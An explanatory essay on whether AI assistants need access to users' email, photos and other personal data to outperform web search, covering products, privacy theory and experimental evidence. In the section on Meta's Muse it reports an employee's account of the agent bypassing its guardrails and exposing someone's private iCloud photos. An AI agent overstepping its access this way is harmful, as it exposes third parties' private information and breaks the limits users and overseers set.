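# Do AI assistants need personal data to outperform web search? Answer quality, privacy and consent

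## The claim, the products and the terms

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot, is a general-purpose AI system that answers questions in its own words and can search the web and use other tools. During 2025 and 2026, the companies that make these assistants began inviting people to connect them to their own email, photos, calendars and files, so that answers can draw on information about the person asking as well as on the web. Google in particular presents this as what will make AI answers more helpful than ordinary search. This raises the questions of whether the answers do get better and what people give up by connecting their data.

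Suppose someone has booked a weekend away with two children and wants to know which restaurants to try near the hotel. A web search, meaning a service that returns a ranked list of pages for a query, produces review sites, a map and perhaps a local guide. The user has to name the hotel, open several pages and choose a restaurant. An assistant without access to personal data starts with the same query and may have to ask which hotel. Once it has the name, it can read the same review pages and write a shortlist with reasons. The shortlist changes if the user adds that one child is four and the other won't eat fish.

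*Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*, Google's post introducing the feature to the conversational part of its search engine, describes almost this case. With permission to read Gmail and Google Photos, AI Mode takes the hotel from the booking confirmation and infers what the family enjoys from old holiday pictures. Its suggestions include an interactive museum for the children and an old-timey ice cream parlour, because the photo library contains so many ice-cream selfies. The booking confirmation saves the user a few words of typing, while the selfies reveal a preference the user might never have thought to type. Much of the dispute over personal data is about how often it adds information that users would not have thought to include.

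Personal context is information about the user beyond the words of the question. Personalisation means using that context to change an answer or a ranking.

### The claim and the case against it

The strong form of the claim is that assistants cannot beat web search without personal context. A single broad class of questions on which an assistant reliably beats search while knowing nothing about the user would refute it. The weak form is that personal context is an advantage on some questions. This is hard to deny, because a question such as "when does my flight leave?" can't be answered without the user's own records. It is still unclear how many questions are like that, and how much personal data helps with the rest.

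Robby Stein, vice-president of product for Google Search, has made the best-known argument for personal context. In a late 2025 podcast interview, reported in Gizmodo's *Google’s Plan to Win the AI Race*, he said that people use AI products less for general facts than for advice and recommendations, such as where to have dinner or travel with the family. Because good advice depends on the person, a system that has learned someone's likes and dislikes from services such as Gmail should give better advice than one without that information. Stein called it "almost weird not to personalize". Simple factual lookups, such as the height of the Empire State Building, would stay the same for everyone.

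Because of that exception, Stein's argument does not support the strong form of the claim. If personal data adds nothing to a factual lookup, any lead an assistant has over search on such questions must come from something else.

The fact that people want advice also doesn't establish that an assistant needs to read their email. In Stein's own example, a person shopping for a couch mentions preferences to the AI as they come to mind. The system combines these remarks with information from earlier conversations and connected services, and sends an alert when the right couch goes on sale. The shopper volunteered much of the useful information, so an assistant that remembered past chats could provide most of this help without ever opening an email.

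Other prominent people want something similar, though for a different reason. Fortune lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Microsoft founder Bill Gates and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI efforts, among those who have long argued that a personal executive assistant will be the most valuable consumer use of AI. That could be true whether or not assistants outperform web search, because people value human executive assistants for tasks such as booking, filing and reminding. Fortune also notes that Google already holds people's search histories, emails and calendars on a scale that competitors may struggle to match, so Google has a commercial stake in the argument being right.

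Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the privacy-focused search engine DuckDuckGo, takes the opposing view. He has long called it a myth that a search engine must track people's search histories to return good results or make money. On this view, the query contains nearly all the information that matters. Weinberg was talking about ranked lists of pages and the advertisements beside them, but his point is arguably stronger for assistants, because they accept much longer questions than a search box encourages. A user can say "two small children, one hates fish, nothing too expensive" when it is relevant, without disclosing anything else.

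Google's post partly concedes this when it advertises that users "don't have to constantly explain" their preferences or plans, since saving effort is a smaller benefit than a better answer. The ice-cream parlour example supports Google's side, because people leave out facts they do not realise are relevant, however willing they are to type. To settle most of the argument, a test would need to compare an assistant that has access to someone's accounts with the same assistant given two or three well-chosen sentences from that person. Using a bare question as the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of personal data, because almost anyone who cares about the answer can add some context.

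### What it means to outperform search

People who say that one system outperforms another may mean that it gives more accurate answers. An accurate answer matches checkable facts, such as whether a restaurant opens on Sundays. Personal context seldom affects accuracy, except when the fact is in the user's own records, like a flight time or a booking reference.

They may instead mean that the answers are more useful to this user. A list of five restaurants can have accurate opening hours and still not help a family whose youngest child is asleep by seven. Usefulness is harder to measure than accuracy because the user has to judge it, and a user's satisfaction is weak evidence on its own. In Google's post, the author describes looking for sneakers and ordering a pair immediately after AI Mode suggested a new style by a brand the author had just bought. The anecdote doesn't include a comparison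 with what an ordinary search for that brand's new styles would have found, and a seller's idea of a good recommendation may differ from a buyer's.

"Outperform" may also mean that more people use the assistant. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026), a list from its May developer conference, reports that AI Mode has more than 1 billion monthly users and that its queries have more than doubled every quarter since launch. It also reports that total Search queries reached a record high in the previous quarter, so Search use had not fallen as AI answers grew. Personal data can't explain the 1 billion figure, because Google announced it while opening its personal-data feature to most of the world, so most users outside the United States had taken up AI Mode without that feature. Usage also depends on where a company places a product, and AI Mode is built into the most widely used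 search engine.

People often cite evidence for one of these meanings as support for another. A popular assistant may be no more accurate than web search, and an answer that fits the user perfectly can still send the family to a restaurant that closed last year.

### Personal context and the products that read it

The data comes from several sources, which reveal different things. Email contains bookings, receipts, delivery notices and messages from other people. Search and browsing history shows what someone has looked up, sometimes only minutes earlier. Schenck (2026), in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence*, reports that Google plans to give recent searches more weight in AI Mode and in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with its search results. Photos show places, companions and possessions; one of Fortune's examples is an assistant that finds a licence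 plate number in a picture. Past chats contain what the user has told the assistant directly. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, describes a memory system that OpenAI introduced in June, which revises its stored information over time. Other sources are the content of the screen, which can be anything, and, more recently, documents and card spending.

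None of this is a statement of what a person wants now. A search for baby clothes, for example, may be for a present. Google concedes in its post that its systems can link unrelated topics or miss the context, and it asks users to correct mistakes. Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026) quotes the sample correction "I'm no longer a vegetarian", which shows how a true record can become outdated.

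Google calls its version Personal Intelligence. It is opt-in, so it stays off until the user turns it on, and the user chooses the connected apps, which are the services the assistant may read. Google's software then selects and condenses the relevant items, because a whole mailbox is far too much for a model to process at once. Google released a trial version in the Gemini app on 14 January 2026 for paying subscribers in the United States. Gemini could already fetch an item from Gmail or Photos on request. Fortune reported that the new version could also reason across sources and offer suggestions unprompted. Google said that Gemini would use the data only where that seemed helpful, and that it had trained the model to avoid unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health.

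The feature came to AI Mode on 22 January, again for American subscribers, and connected to Gmail and Photos. On 17 March Google made it free for users in the United States. On 19 May it extended the AI Mode version to almost 200 countries and territories in 98 languages, but not to much of Europe, according to Engadget's *All the news you might have missed from Google I/O 2026* (2026). Google added Calendar to the connected apps later in the year. On 23 November Stein (2026) announced a connection to Google Wallet, the company's payments app, with Drive and the Gemini app to follow within weeks, in *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours*. Through Wallet, AI Mode can look at a person's spending and suggest savings or a better use of card rewards. It can read the accounts but cannot move money, according to Newsroom America.

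Google's main competitors now offer similar access. ChatGPT users can connect several Google accounts. In *I connected multiple Gmail accounts to ChatGPT*, Singh (2026) linked four and preferred the result to Gemini, which could not yet combine accounts that way. Subscribers to OpenAI's Plus and Pro plans can also set ChatGPT a task that starts whenever a new Gmail message arrives (OpenAI, *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, 2026). On 14 September, Apple released an English beta of Siri AI, which can search a user's messages, emails and photos and answer questions about what is on the screen (Apple, 2026). By January, Microsoft had given Copilot a long-term memory and links to Gmail and Google Drive. Copilot's connectors also bring in workplace material, such as project boards and customer records, within each employee's existing permissions (Microsoft, 2026). Meta offers some of the broadest access.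 Its Muse agent can connect to email, calendar, payment, health, shopping and smart-home apps, and it can answer questions, send messages and book travel. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September and in the European Union on 7 December (*Meet Muse*, 2026).

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes the agent as "secure, private", but employees who tested it were less sure. In a Reuters report that ran in The Jerusalem Post as *Zuckerberg launches 'personal superintelligence' plan, Muse agent*, one employee found Muse so useful on a honeymoon that it had become "the third participant". Another described asking an agent to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and said it bypassed its guardrails and exposed somebody's personal iCloud photos. These are individual accounts from one company, so they don't show how often such things happen. They do show that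 the access that makes an agent useful can also expose information unintentionally.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory of contextual integrity in a 2004 article, "Privacy as Contextual Integrity", and developed it in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). Under the theory, a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. This test is more discriminating than asking whether an email is private, which helps little when the user can read it, the mail provider stores it, and the user has agreed to connect the account. Nissenbaum describes a flow by five parameters: the type of data, the subject (the person it is about), the sender, the recipient, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes, such as in confidence or in return for payment.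 A change in any one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

Suppose a friend is joining the weekend trip and emails the user to say that she has coeliac disease, needs gluten-free food, and would rather the rest of the party didn't hear about the diagnosis. The data type is a medical condition, the friend is both subject and sender, the user is the recipient, and the transmission principle is confidentiality. The user then asks an assistant with access to Gmail to pick a restaurant. If it reads the email and proposes places with a gluten-free kitchen, the user learns nothing new and the friend gets a meal she can eat. But the company that runs the assistant is now also a recipient, and although the user opted in, the friend never agreed to this.

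If the assistant then messages the whole party to say it chose this restaurant because of her coeliac disease, that is clearly a breach. The fact and the person it describes are the same as before, but the assistant has now shared it with different people, and not in confidence.

Sam Altman described nearly this problem in late 2025, in a conversation with the Stanford professor Dan Boneh quoted by Gizmodo. Altman said people can trust a spouse to judge what to tell to whom, but models "don't really do this very well yet". Someone who has discussed an illness with an assistant, he said, would not want it to pass the details to an online shop while buying something. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the birthday-party report from Meta dates from September 2026.

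Contextual integrity gives a less certain answer when the assistant reads the friend's email and tells nobody, because the theory takes its norms from established practice, and there is little established practice for software that answers questions from other people's emails. Mail providers have scanned messages for spam for decades, and few correspondents mind. Many would mind if the user hired a stranger to read everything they had ever sent. An assistant falls somewhere between the two, and most of its users' friends have not yet had reason to say which it is closer to.

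## When knowing the person changes the best answer

The friend's email about her coeliac disease mattered only because the user wanted a restaurant. If the user had asked what time the museum opens, nothing in the mailbox could have improved the answer. How much personal context helps depends on the question, and most questions fall into one of four kinds.

### Four kinds of question

Public facts, such as the symptoms of gout, the year a bridge opened or a museum's opening hours, are the same for everyone who asks. Personal context can at most improve how an assistant explains them. For example, a rheumatologist and a worried patient want different accounts of gout.

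Ambiguous queries contain words that mean different things to different people. *A Large-scale Evaluation and Analysis of Personalized Search Strategies* (Dou, Song and Wen, 2007) gives the example of "mouse", which may mean rodents to a biologist and computer accessories to a programmer. Personal context helps a system choose the right meaning, but the user can also help by adding one more word to the query.

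A clear request for advice may still have no single best answer, because the answer depends on the person's preferences or constraints. Two people who want a restaurant near the same hotel may differ in diet, budget and the ages of their children. Personal context can supply details that the user leaves out, as the ice-cream selfies did.

Some questions are lookups in the user's own records, such as when a flight leaves or what the plumber charged in March. The personal data contains the answer, but the assistant needs only narrow access to it. To report a flight time, the assistant has to find one email and doesn't need to know what the user is like.

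Many requests combine personal lookups, advice and public facts. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence*, published in January 2026, uses the example "Plan a list of restaurants for my upcoming trip that are near my hotel". The hotel and the dates are personal details to look up, the choice of restaurant is advice, and whether the restaurant opens on Sundays is a public fact.

### Putting a number on context

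Decision theorists measure the value of a piece of information by how much better someone can choose after learning it. For a question q and personal context c, that value is

V = E_c[max_a E(u(a) | q, c)] − max_a E(u(a) | q)

Here q is the question as the user typed it, and c is the information the system has about the user beyond those words. A possible answer is a, and u(a) is how useful that answer is to the person who asked. E is an average over whatever is unknown to the system, and what is known comes after the vertical bar. For example, E(u(a) | q) is the average usefulness of answer a across everybody who might have typed q, and max_a selects the answer with the highest average. In the first half of the formula, the system has c before it chooses, so it can give different users different answers. E_c then averages the results over the contexts of everyone who asks. V is the difference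 in average usefulness between choosing with c and choosing without it.

V is zero when the best answer is the same in every context. This is true of public facts and of advice where one option suits everyone best, even if some people would enjoy it more than others. When the user asks for something in their own records, V is nearly the whole usefulness of the answer, because without the records the system can only guess or tell the user where to look.

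To see how the calculation works for advice, suppose a town has two restaurants. Of the people who ask for a restaurant recommendation, 60% eat meat and 40% are vegetarian.

| Suggestion | Worth to a meat eater | Worth to a vegetarian | Average over all askers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steakhouse for everyone | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Vegetarian restaurant for everyone | 5 | 9 | 6.6 |
| Restaurant matched to diet | 10 | 9 | 9.6 |

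An assistant that doesn't know anyone's diet does best by sending everyone to the vegetarian restaurant, and scores 6.6. Most of them eat meat, but a meat eater can still have a decent dinner there. An assistant that knows each person's diet scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6, so knowing their diets adds 3.0 points.

That value depends on how divided the askers are. If 95% of them ate meat, the steakhouse would score 9.5 as a suggestion for everyone and the matched suggestion 9.95, so knowing diet would add only 0.45 on average. But it would raise the score for the few vegetarians from 0 to 9. Average gains can look negligible even when personal context matters a great deal to a minority.

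Systems also make mistakes about people. Suppose the assistant infers diet from old receipts and gets it wrong 20% of the time. Meat eaters then average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, vegetarians average 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2, and the overall score falls from 9.6 to 8.28. That is still well above 6.6, but the misread vegetarians, who make up 8% of all askers, are worse off than if the assistant had known nothing about them. It sends them to a steakhouse instead of somewhere they would have liked.

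Each percentage point of error reduces the gain by 0.066, so the gain disappears at an error rate of about 45%. An assistant with an accurate estimate of its error rate could ignore guesses that poor and go back to suggesting the vegetarian restaurant. In theory, V can therefore never be negative, because a system that uses context correctly can always disregard it. In practice, personal data does make answers worse when a system relies on a doubtful inference or applies a true fact to a question where it isn't relevant.

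### Asking the user

The assistant could also ask whether the user eats meat. Suppose the interruption lowers the score by 0.5. Asking then scores 9.1, assuming that people know their own diet and answer truthfully. Perfect stored data scores 9.6, which is only 0.5 more than asking but 3.0 more than doing neither. Reading someone's receipts to learn their diet is therefore worthwhile here only if they mind it less than answering one short question.

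With a 20% error rate, stored data scores 8.28 and asking is clearly better. Stored data scores higher than asking only if it is wrong less than about 8% of the time. Asking also reveals what the user wants tonight, which may not match the receipts if a vegetarian colleague is coming to dinner.

Showing several options can achieve the same result. If a page lists both restaurants with a line about each menu, a vegetarian will skip the steakhouse without disclosing their diet. Reading the list takes a few extra seconds, and if that also lowers the score by 0.5, the list scores 9.1 as well. Web search has always worked like this, which limits how much personalisation can add to it.

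Asking becomes less attractive as the number of relevant details grows. Six questions at 0.5 each would use up the entire gain of 3.0. People also can't always say what they want. In *Potential for Personalization*, Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2010) had Microsoft employees rate search results by personal relevance and asked some of them to write down what they were looking for. Three people who chose the query "Microsoft" gave almost identical descriptions, roughly that they wanted information about the company. Yet they gave the same rating to only one of the 40 results, the company's home page. Twenty-six of the results were relevant to at least one of the three, but two or more ratings agreed on only six of those.

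This is weaker evidence against asking than it first appears. The participants had picked "Microsoft" from a prepared list, so they had to invent a purpose for it, and they wrote a single line with nobody to ask a follow-up question. Another participant clarified that "trailblazer" meant the Chevrolet car. That ruled out the basketball team, but it would have taken a second question to learn whether the person wanted prices or safety ratings. Dou and colleagues cite earlier research in which most users were reluctant to give search engines explicit feedback about results or their interests, but filling in a profile is more of a chore than answering a question mid-conversation. Asking probably works well for constraints such as diet and budget, and less well for tastes that people recognise but struggle to describe.

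### How much people disagree about search results

Search engines had years of personal data before assistants existed, and researchers used it to test whether knowing the person improved results. Teevan and colleagues scored ranked lists using discounted cumulative gain (DCG). Each result has a gain of 2 if the user finds it highly relevant, 1 if relevant and 0 if irrelevant. DCG adds the first result's gain in full and divides each later gain by the logarithm of the result's position, so a good page near the bottom adds little. Normalised DCG (nDCG) divides this total by the total for the best possible ordering of the same results, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

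In one of their examples, two people rated ten results for "slr digital camera". User A found four of them relevant. User B found one highly relevant and two relevant, and two of those three were also on A's list. A ranking made for one person alone scores 1.00 for that person. The best shared ranking scores 0.97 for A and 0.96 for B. The researchers call the difference between the individual and shared scores the potential for personalization. It is small for this pair because their choices overlap, and it grows as more people share a list.

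*Characterizing the Value of Personalizing Search* (2007), an earlier study by the same researchers, measured this with 15 people and 131 queries. On five queries that at least six people had rated, the best possible shared ranking had a DCG 23% higher than the search engine's ranking, and the best possible individual rankings were 38% higher. About 60% of the possible improvement was therefore available from a better shared ranking, without knowing anything about the individual. The researchers expected a shared ranking to do worse for a larger group, which would increase the part that depends on the person. Both figures are upper limits because the rankings were based on people's own ratings, which no search engine has in advance.

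The 2010 paper also tested how much of this potential a real system could capture. Its system, which was surprisingly similar to today's connected apps, built a profile from the web pages, emails, calendar items and documents on each person's computer, and combined this with a record of the sites the person had visited. On 699 sets of ratings from 125 people, the ordinary web ranking had an nDCG of 0.57. Ranking by the content of people's files scored 0.47 and ranking by their browsing scored 0.53, so either kind of personal data on its own did worse than a search engine that used no information about the user. Combining all three raised the score to 0.59.

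The improvement of 0.02 was statistically significant but small compared with the remaining gap. This is partly because the search engine already used links between pages and other signals from millions of people, which were better evidence of a good page than any one person's files.

In a five-week trial, 170 Microsoft employees used a version that showed three personalised results above the normal ones. They clicked in that area for 5.5% of queries when the results were personalised and 4.3% when the area repeated the top web results. They clicked there most often, 26% of the time, when the page they wanted was far down the ordinary list. The comparison with unpersonalised results isn't entirely fair. The system chose some of those cases at random, but most were queries for which the profile contained too little relevant material, and people may click differently on those queries anyway.

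### Which queries benefited

Dou and colleagues looked for a way to predict which queries would benefit. They used click entropy, which measures how widely people's clicks are spread:

H(q) = −Σ p(d|q) log2 p(d|q)

Here p(d|q) is the share of clicks for query q that went to page d, and the sum runs over every page that anyone clicked. If everyone clicks the same page, H is 0. An even split between two pages gives 1, and among four gives 2. The query "Google" has very low entropy because nearly everybody who types it wants Google's home page.

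The researchers took 12 days of searches by 10,000 American users of Microsoft's MSN search engine in August 2006. They used the first 11 days to learn about each person and the last day to test five methods of reordering the results. A method scored higher if it moved the pages people had clicked towards the top. On queries with an entropy between 0 and 0.5, the best method improved the score by 0.37%, which was not statistically significant. On queries with an entropy of 2.5 or more, roughly equivalent to an even split of clicks among five or six pages, the two best methods improved it by 23.37% and 23.68%.

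The better of the two gained only 1.39% on average across all test queries. On 57% of the queries, users had clicked only the top results, so reordering could not help.

Click entropy can also be high because each person clicks several pages, as people do when researching a topic, rather than because people disagree. Entropy also doesn't measure how much the choice matters. In the restaurant example, if everyone clicks the restaurant that suits them, entropy is 0.97 whether they prefer it strongly or only slightly. Click entropy is useful for finding queries that might benefit from personal context, but V also depends on how much worse the wrong answer would be.

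The two successful methods learned little about anyone's tastes. One promoted pages the user had clicked before for the same query, which is closer to looking something up in the user's own records than to giving better advice. The other also used clicks by similar users. About a third of the test queries were repeats by the same person. On the repeats where there was room for improvement, remembering past clicks raised the score from 45.7 to 59.5 out of 100. It made no difference on queries that were new to the user, because there were no past clicks to use.

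The other three methods built a profile of each user's interests across 67 topics, and they worsened results for more queries than they improved. In one of the paper's examples, a sports fan who types "office" probably wants help with software, not sports pages. Profiles of long-term interests became less reliable for the most active users, whose histories contained more searches unrelated to the current one. Dou and colleagues blamed some of this on their own rough implementation, and later work supported that explanation.

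*Modeling the Impact of Short- and Long-Term Behavior on Search Personalization* (Bennett, White and colleagues, 2012) describes a machine-learning model that could weight parts of a user's history differently for each query. The model reordered Bing's top ten results, using eight weeks of logs from about 155,000 regular users. Every version improved on Bing's own ranking, including the one that used only long-term history. A page counted as a success if the user clicked it and then clicked nothing else for at least 30 seconds, or if it was the last click of the session.

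Long-term history helped most with the first query of a session, when people type short and often ambiguous queries. Its contribution then fell quickly. By the fifth query, the user's activity in the current session accounted for half of the gain from personalisation. This matters for privacy because a system can use the current session and then discard it. An assistant gets similar information from the earlier turns of a conversation, without access to the user's email.

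Even with all the history available, personalisation measurably changed the quality of the results for only 9.05% of queries, and with session data alone for 5.42%. Session data improved results for the affected queries by more than 4 points on a 100-point scale, but by only about 0.2 points across all queries. The study included only people who had used Bing successfully in each of the previous six weeks, so it doesn't show what happens for occasional users, about whom a search engine knows less.

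### Google's retreat from personalisation and its return

These experiments measured what personalisation could do, while *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), by Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues, measured what Google was doing. Google had introduced personalised search in 2004 and extended it in 2009 to people without Google accounts. By 2011, critics worried about filter bubbles, in which people see only what an algorithm expects them to like, but Google's *Some thoughts on personalization* (2011) described the searcher's interests and contacts as "a narrow class of context" with a subtle but important influence on results.

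Hannak and colleagues paid 200 Americans to run searches while logged in to their own Google accounts. For every search, two new accounts ran the same query at the same time, to measure how much results varied for reasons unrelated to the user. Beyond that variation, 11.7% of results differed for the real users. The researchers considered this a lower limit, because Google disabled some personalisation on the unencrypted connection that the experiment required.

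The most personalised queries included shop names such as Gap and Home Depot, and much of the difference came from users seeing branches in different places. The least personalised included "what is gout", "what is lupus" and "gila monster facts", so Google was already treating public facts much the same for everyone.

The researchers then created accounts that differed in one respect at a time. Location changed the results, and being logged in changed their order. Age, gender, past searches, past clicks and browsing history had no measurable effect, except for very recent activity. Someone who searched for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters" saw results about the clothing chain's connections to Hawaii as well as its local shop, but this effect disappeared after ten minutes. The artificial accounts had only a week of history, so the test may have missed effects of longer histories. The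 study also measured only whether results differed, not whether the differences helped users.

Google later confirmed much of this. In September 2018 it told CNBC that it personalised search rankings very little, using only the searcher's location or immediately preceding search. Schwartz reports in *Google admits it’s using very limited personalization in search results* that Google had done a lot of testing and found that personalisation rarely improved results. Pandu Nayak, who led ranking at Google, said a query usually has "so much context that the opportunity for personalization is just very limited".

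Google published no figures with that statement, and it had a reason to play down personalisation while Facebook and Twitter faced criticism for their news feeds. DuckDuckGo disputed the statement within months, publishing a study to argue that Google's results still created filter bubbles. A reporter for Search Engine Land tried "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations" in normal and private browsing and saw only minor differences. Google attributed such differences mainly to location, language, the time of the search and small delays in updating its data centres. Hannak and colleagues used simultaneous control accounts because these factors change results for everybody, so differences between two people's screens are poor evidence of personalisation.

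Google has since brought back some personalisation. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Are Google Search Results More Personalized?*, Google still described personalisation as rare and light in 2021, and began using the previous query somewhat more in 2023. By November 2024, professionals who track search rankings were reporting larger differences between logged-in and anonymous results, though these were impressions and not a controlled test. The next month, Google began labelling personalised results and offering a link to remove the personalisation. Google now explains on its help page that a user's search history can change the order of results, or move videos above websites for somebody who usually watches videos, but that results sometimes look the same with personalisation turned off.

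Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Personalizing Some AI Overviews & AI Mode Answers* (2026) reports that Robby Stein confirmed in January 2026 that Google was also personalising some AI Overviews and AI Mode answers. Search Engine Roundtable thought the effect was very limited at that stage. Google's argument has also changed. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said in an interview reported by PPC Land that unpersonalised keyword search makes everything look the same, whereas personalisation brings up specialist reviewers, small merchants and local journalists.

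Reid and Nayak could both be right, because they were describing different sets of searches. Nayak was describing all the queries a search engine receives, many of which are attempts to find a known website or check a fact. Reid was describing searches where people's tastes differ, such as shopping. But exposure for specialist sites benefits publishers first, and doesn't necessarily give the person searching a better answer.

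The modest gains in the older experiments may also understate how much personal details can improve an assistant's advice. Dou, Bennett and their colleagues only reordered pages that the search engine had already found, so personal data could not help if none of the top ten suited a family with small children. An assistant that knows the neighbourhood and the children's ages, whether from an email or from the user, can run a different search.

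## How assistants compare with search when neither knows the user

Assistants can outperform web search without knowing anything about the user, but in controlled experiments their clearest advantage has been speed. People using assistants have usually been about as accurate as people using search, and much less accurate when the model made a mistake and nobody checked its answer. Most of these experiments used models that companies have since replaced, so the results are a better guide to which questions suit each tool than to how good today's assistants are.

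### Comparing products

In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 Americans to choose vehicles for an imaginary delivery firm (*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, 2025). Each of the five tasks named two SUVs, and the better choice was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. The GPT-3.5 tool couldn't hold a conversation or search the web, so it relied on what the model had learned in training.

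The task stated the criterion, so the best answer was the same for everyone. People using the AI tool averaged 1.6 minutes per task, compared with 3.4 minutes for those using the search engine. AI users often asked for the whole comparison at once, while many search users looked up one car at a time. On the first four tasks, AI users chose correctly 95% of the time and search users 92%, a difference that could be due to chance.

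For the last task, the researchers picked a car that GPT-3.5 usually got wrong, the Toyota 4Runner. The model tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task required the figure with the seats folded down. 47% of AI users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search users. Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 30 asked a single question, and 23 of those accepted a wrong answer. All 11 who asked four or more questions got accurate figures and chose correctly.

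AI users rated their experience 4.4 out of 5, against 3.1 for search users, and the two groups considered their tools about equally reliable. But more than half of the AI users had just made the wrong choice, so their satisfaction was a poor guide to accuracy. In a second experiment with 120 people and an older model, highlighting doubtful figures in red led many people to check the answer and raised accuracy on the difficult task from 26% to 53%.

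Search users also had help from existing web pages. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), the first version of the paper, notes that many websites compare particular pairs of cars. A current assistant can read those pages too, which should prevent many errors like the 4Runner one but doesn't stop people from accepting the first answer they see.

So the strong claim is wrong about speed when people compare options on a stated measure. The tool's accuracy problems did not come from a lack of personal context either, because access to a user's email would not have corrected its figure for a Toyota's cargo space.

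### Learning about a subject and finding services

Assistants and search engines perform more similarly when people research public facts. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment for the UK government's AI Security Institute in which 1,147 UK residents each researched two political topics, such as immigration or climate change. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and the rest used a search engine. Before and after their research, participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale.

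Research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones by almost the same amount for chatbot users and search users. The estimated difference between the groups was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. That range includes all the differences the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible, but also some larger ones, so the study doesn't rule out a small real difference. Chatbot users finished the two topics a little sooner, in 17.9 minutes against 19.8. The researchers did not test the newer chatbots that can search the web.

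Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* also found, in two American survey experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, that ChatGPT and Google users learned about the same amount, though ChatGPT users understood the material better. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), a small study of people learning about nutrition, the Google group averaged 12.86 on the final test and the ChatGPT group 11.62, but the difference was not statistically significant. ChatGPT users did worse on a question about plant and animal protein, possibly because, according to their diaries, the chatbot had suggested mostly meat unless they asked for something else. A page of search results often shows some variety without being asked.

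*Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation* (Simmich, 2025) compared Google with Microsoft's Copilot, which could search the web, on practical questions about Australian health services. In one scenario, a wheelchair user in a rural town wants help with the cost of travelling to look for work. The 97 participants, all from Queensland, averaged 68.2% with Copilot and 65.9% with Google, though results varied more between tasks than these averages suggest.

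| Task | Copilot users | Google users |
|---|---|---|
| Name the service that handles aged-care applications | 84% correct | 58% correct |
| List the criteria for a mobility allowance | 4.67 out of 6 | 3.43 out of 6 |
| Identify a travel subsidy for a patient | 86% correct | 80% correct |
| Find telehealth physiotherapy clinics | 1.47 out of 2 | 1.40 out of 2 |
| Find nearby aged-care providers | 1.20 out of 2 | 1.12 out of 2 |
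| Find a nearby mental health centre | 53% correct | 69% correct |
| Give a helpline number for someone who struggles with English | 64% correct | 79% correct |

Only the differences in the top two rows are too large to put down to chance, but the overall pattern makes sense. Copilot helped most when people had to work out which service applied or gather rules from official pages. Google's users may have had an advantage with addresses and phone numbers, which a results page often displays directly.

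The scoring favoured Copilot somewhat. Simmich gave points for correct information and deducted none for errors. Copilot users wrote answers more than twice as long, which helps when the task is to list criteria. On the other hand, participants used the free version of Copilot from late 2024, and Simmich had found in checks before the study that the paid assistants then available were substantially more accurate than the free ones.

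### Browsing without a clear aim

Assistants ought to be good at vague requests, such as a fun evening with friends, because people can't express them with search filters. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) tested this in March and April 2026 with 362 people from New York and New Jersey. Participants chose a live event from about 4,000 on sale through Ticketmaster in New York City. One group had a keyword box and menus for the date and type of event. Another had only a chat window, running on one of three OpenAI models, and a third had both menus and chat.

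To measure how much people valued their choice, the researchers asked them to choose between the ticket and various amounts of cash. One participant in 20 received the ticket or the money, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly.

| Interface | Average search time | Average value of chosen event | Satisfaction with event (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menus | 2.75 minutes | $27.93 | 5.88 |
| Chat | 3.57 minutes | $24.97 | 5.32 |
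| Both | 2.91 minutes | $30.44 | 6.04 |

People with only the chat window took longest and were least satisfied. They also valued their events significantly less than people who had both chat and menus, though the difference between them and people with only menus could be due to chance. Chat did worse mainly for people who were browsing. Those looking for a particular artist, venue or team did just as well with it.

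Allu and Kagan attribute this to what people could see. Without a menu, participants had to guess what was on offer, so they asked for kinds of events that weren't in the catalogue or searched too narrowly. They also put so much effort into writing prompts that they often picked something near the top of the list without looking at the rest.

The people with menus did better than the chat users, and without any personal data. Much of what the chat users lacked was information about the catalogue, though an assistant familiar with their tastes might also have suggested better events.

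The experiment is also a limited test of assistants. Its menus covered one company's catalogue, which is much simpler to search than the web. More capable models did no better, but all three models received the same list of events from a fixed retrieval system and differed only in how they worded the reply. The result therefore doesn't show how well a current assistant would do if it could run several searches of its own and ask what the user had enjoyed recently.

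### Accuracy and guessing

Early assistants with web access made many mistakes. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT Search in 2024, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked it to identify the sources of quotations. According to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), it was confidently wrong in 146 of 200 attempts. The task was hard and the product was new, and the result is weak evidence of how well current assistants perform.

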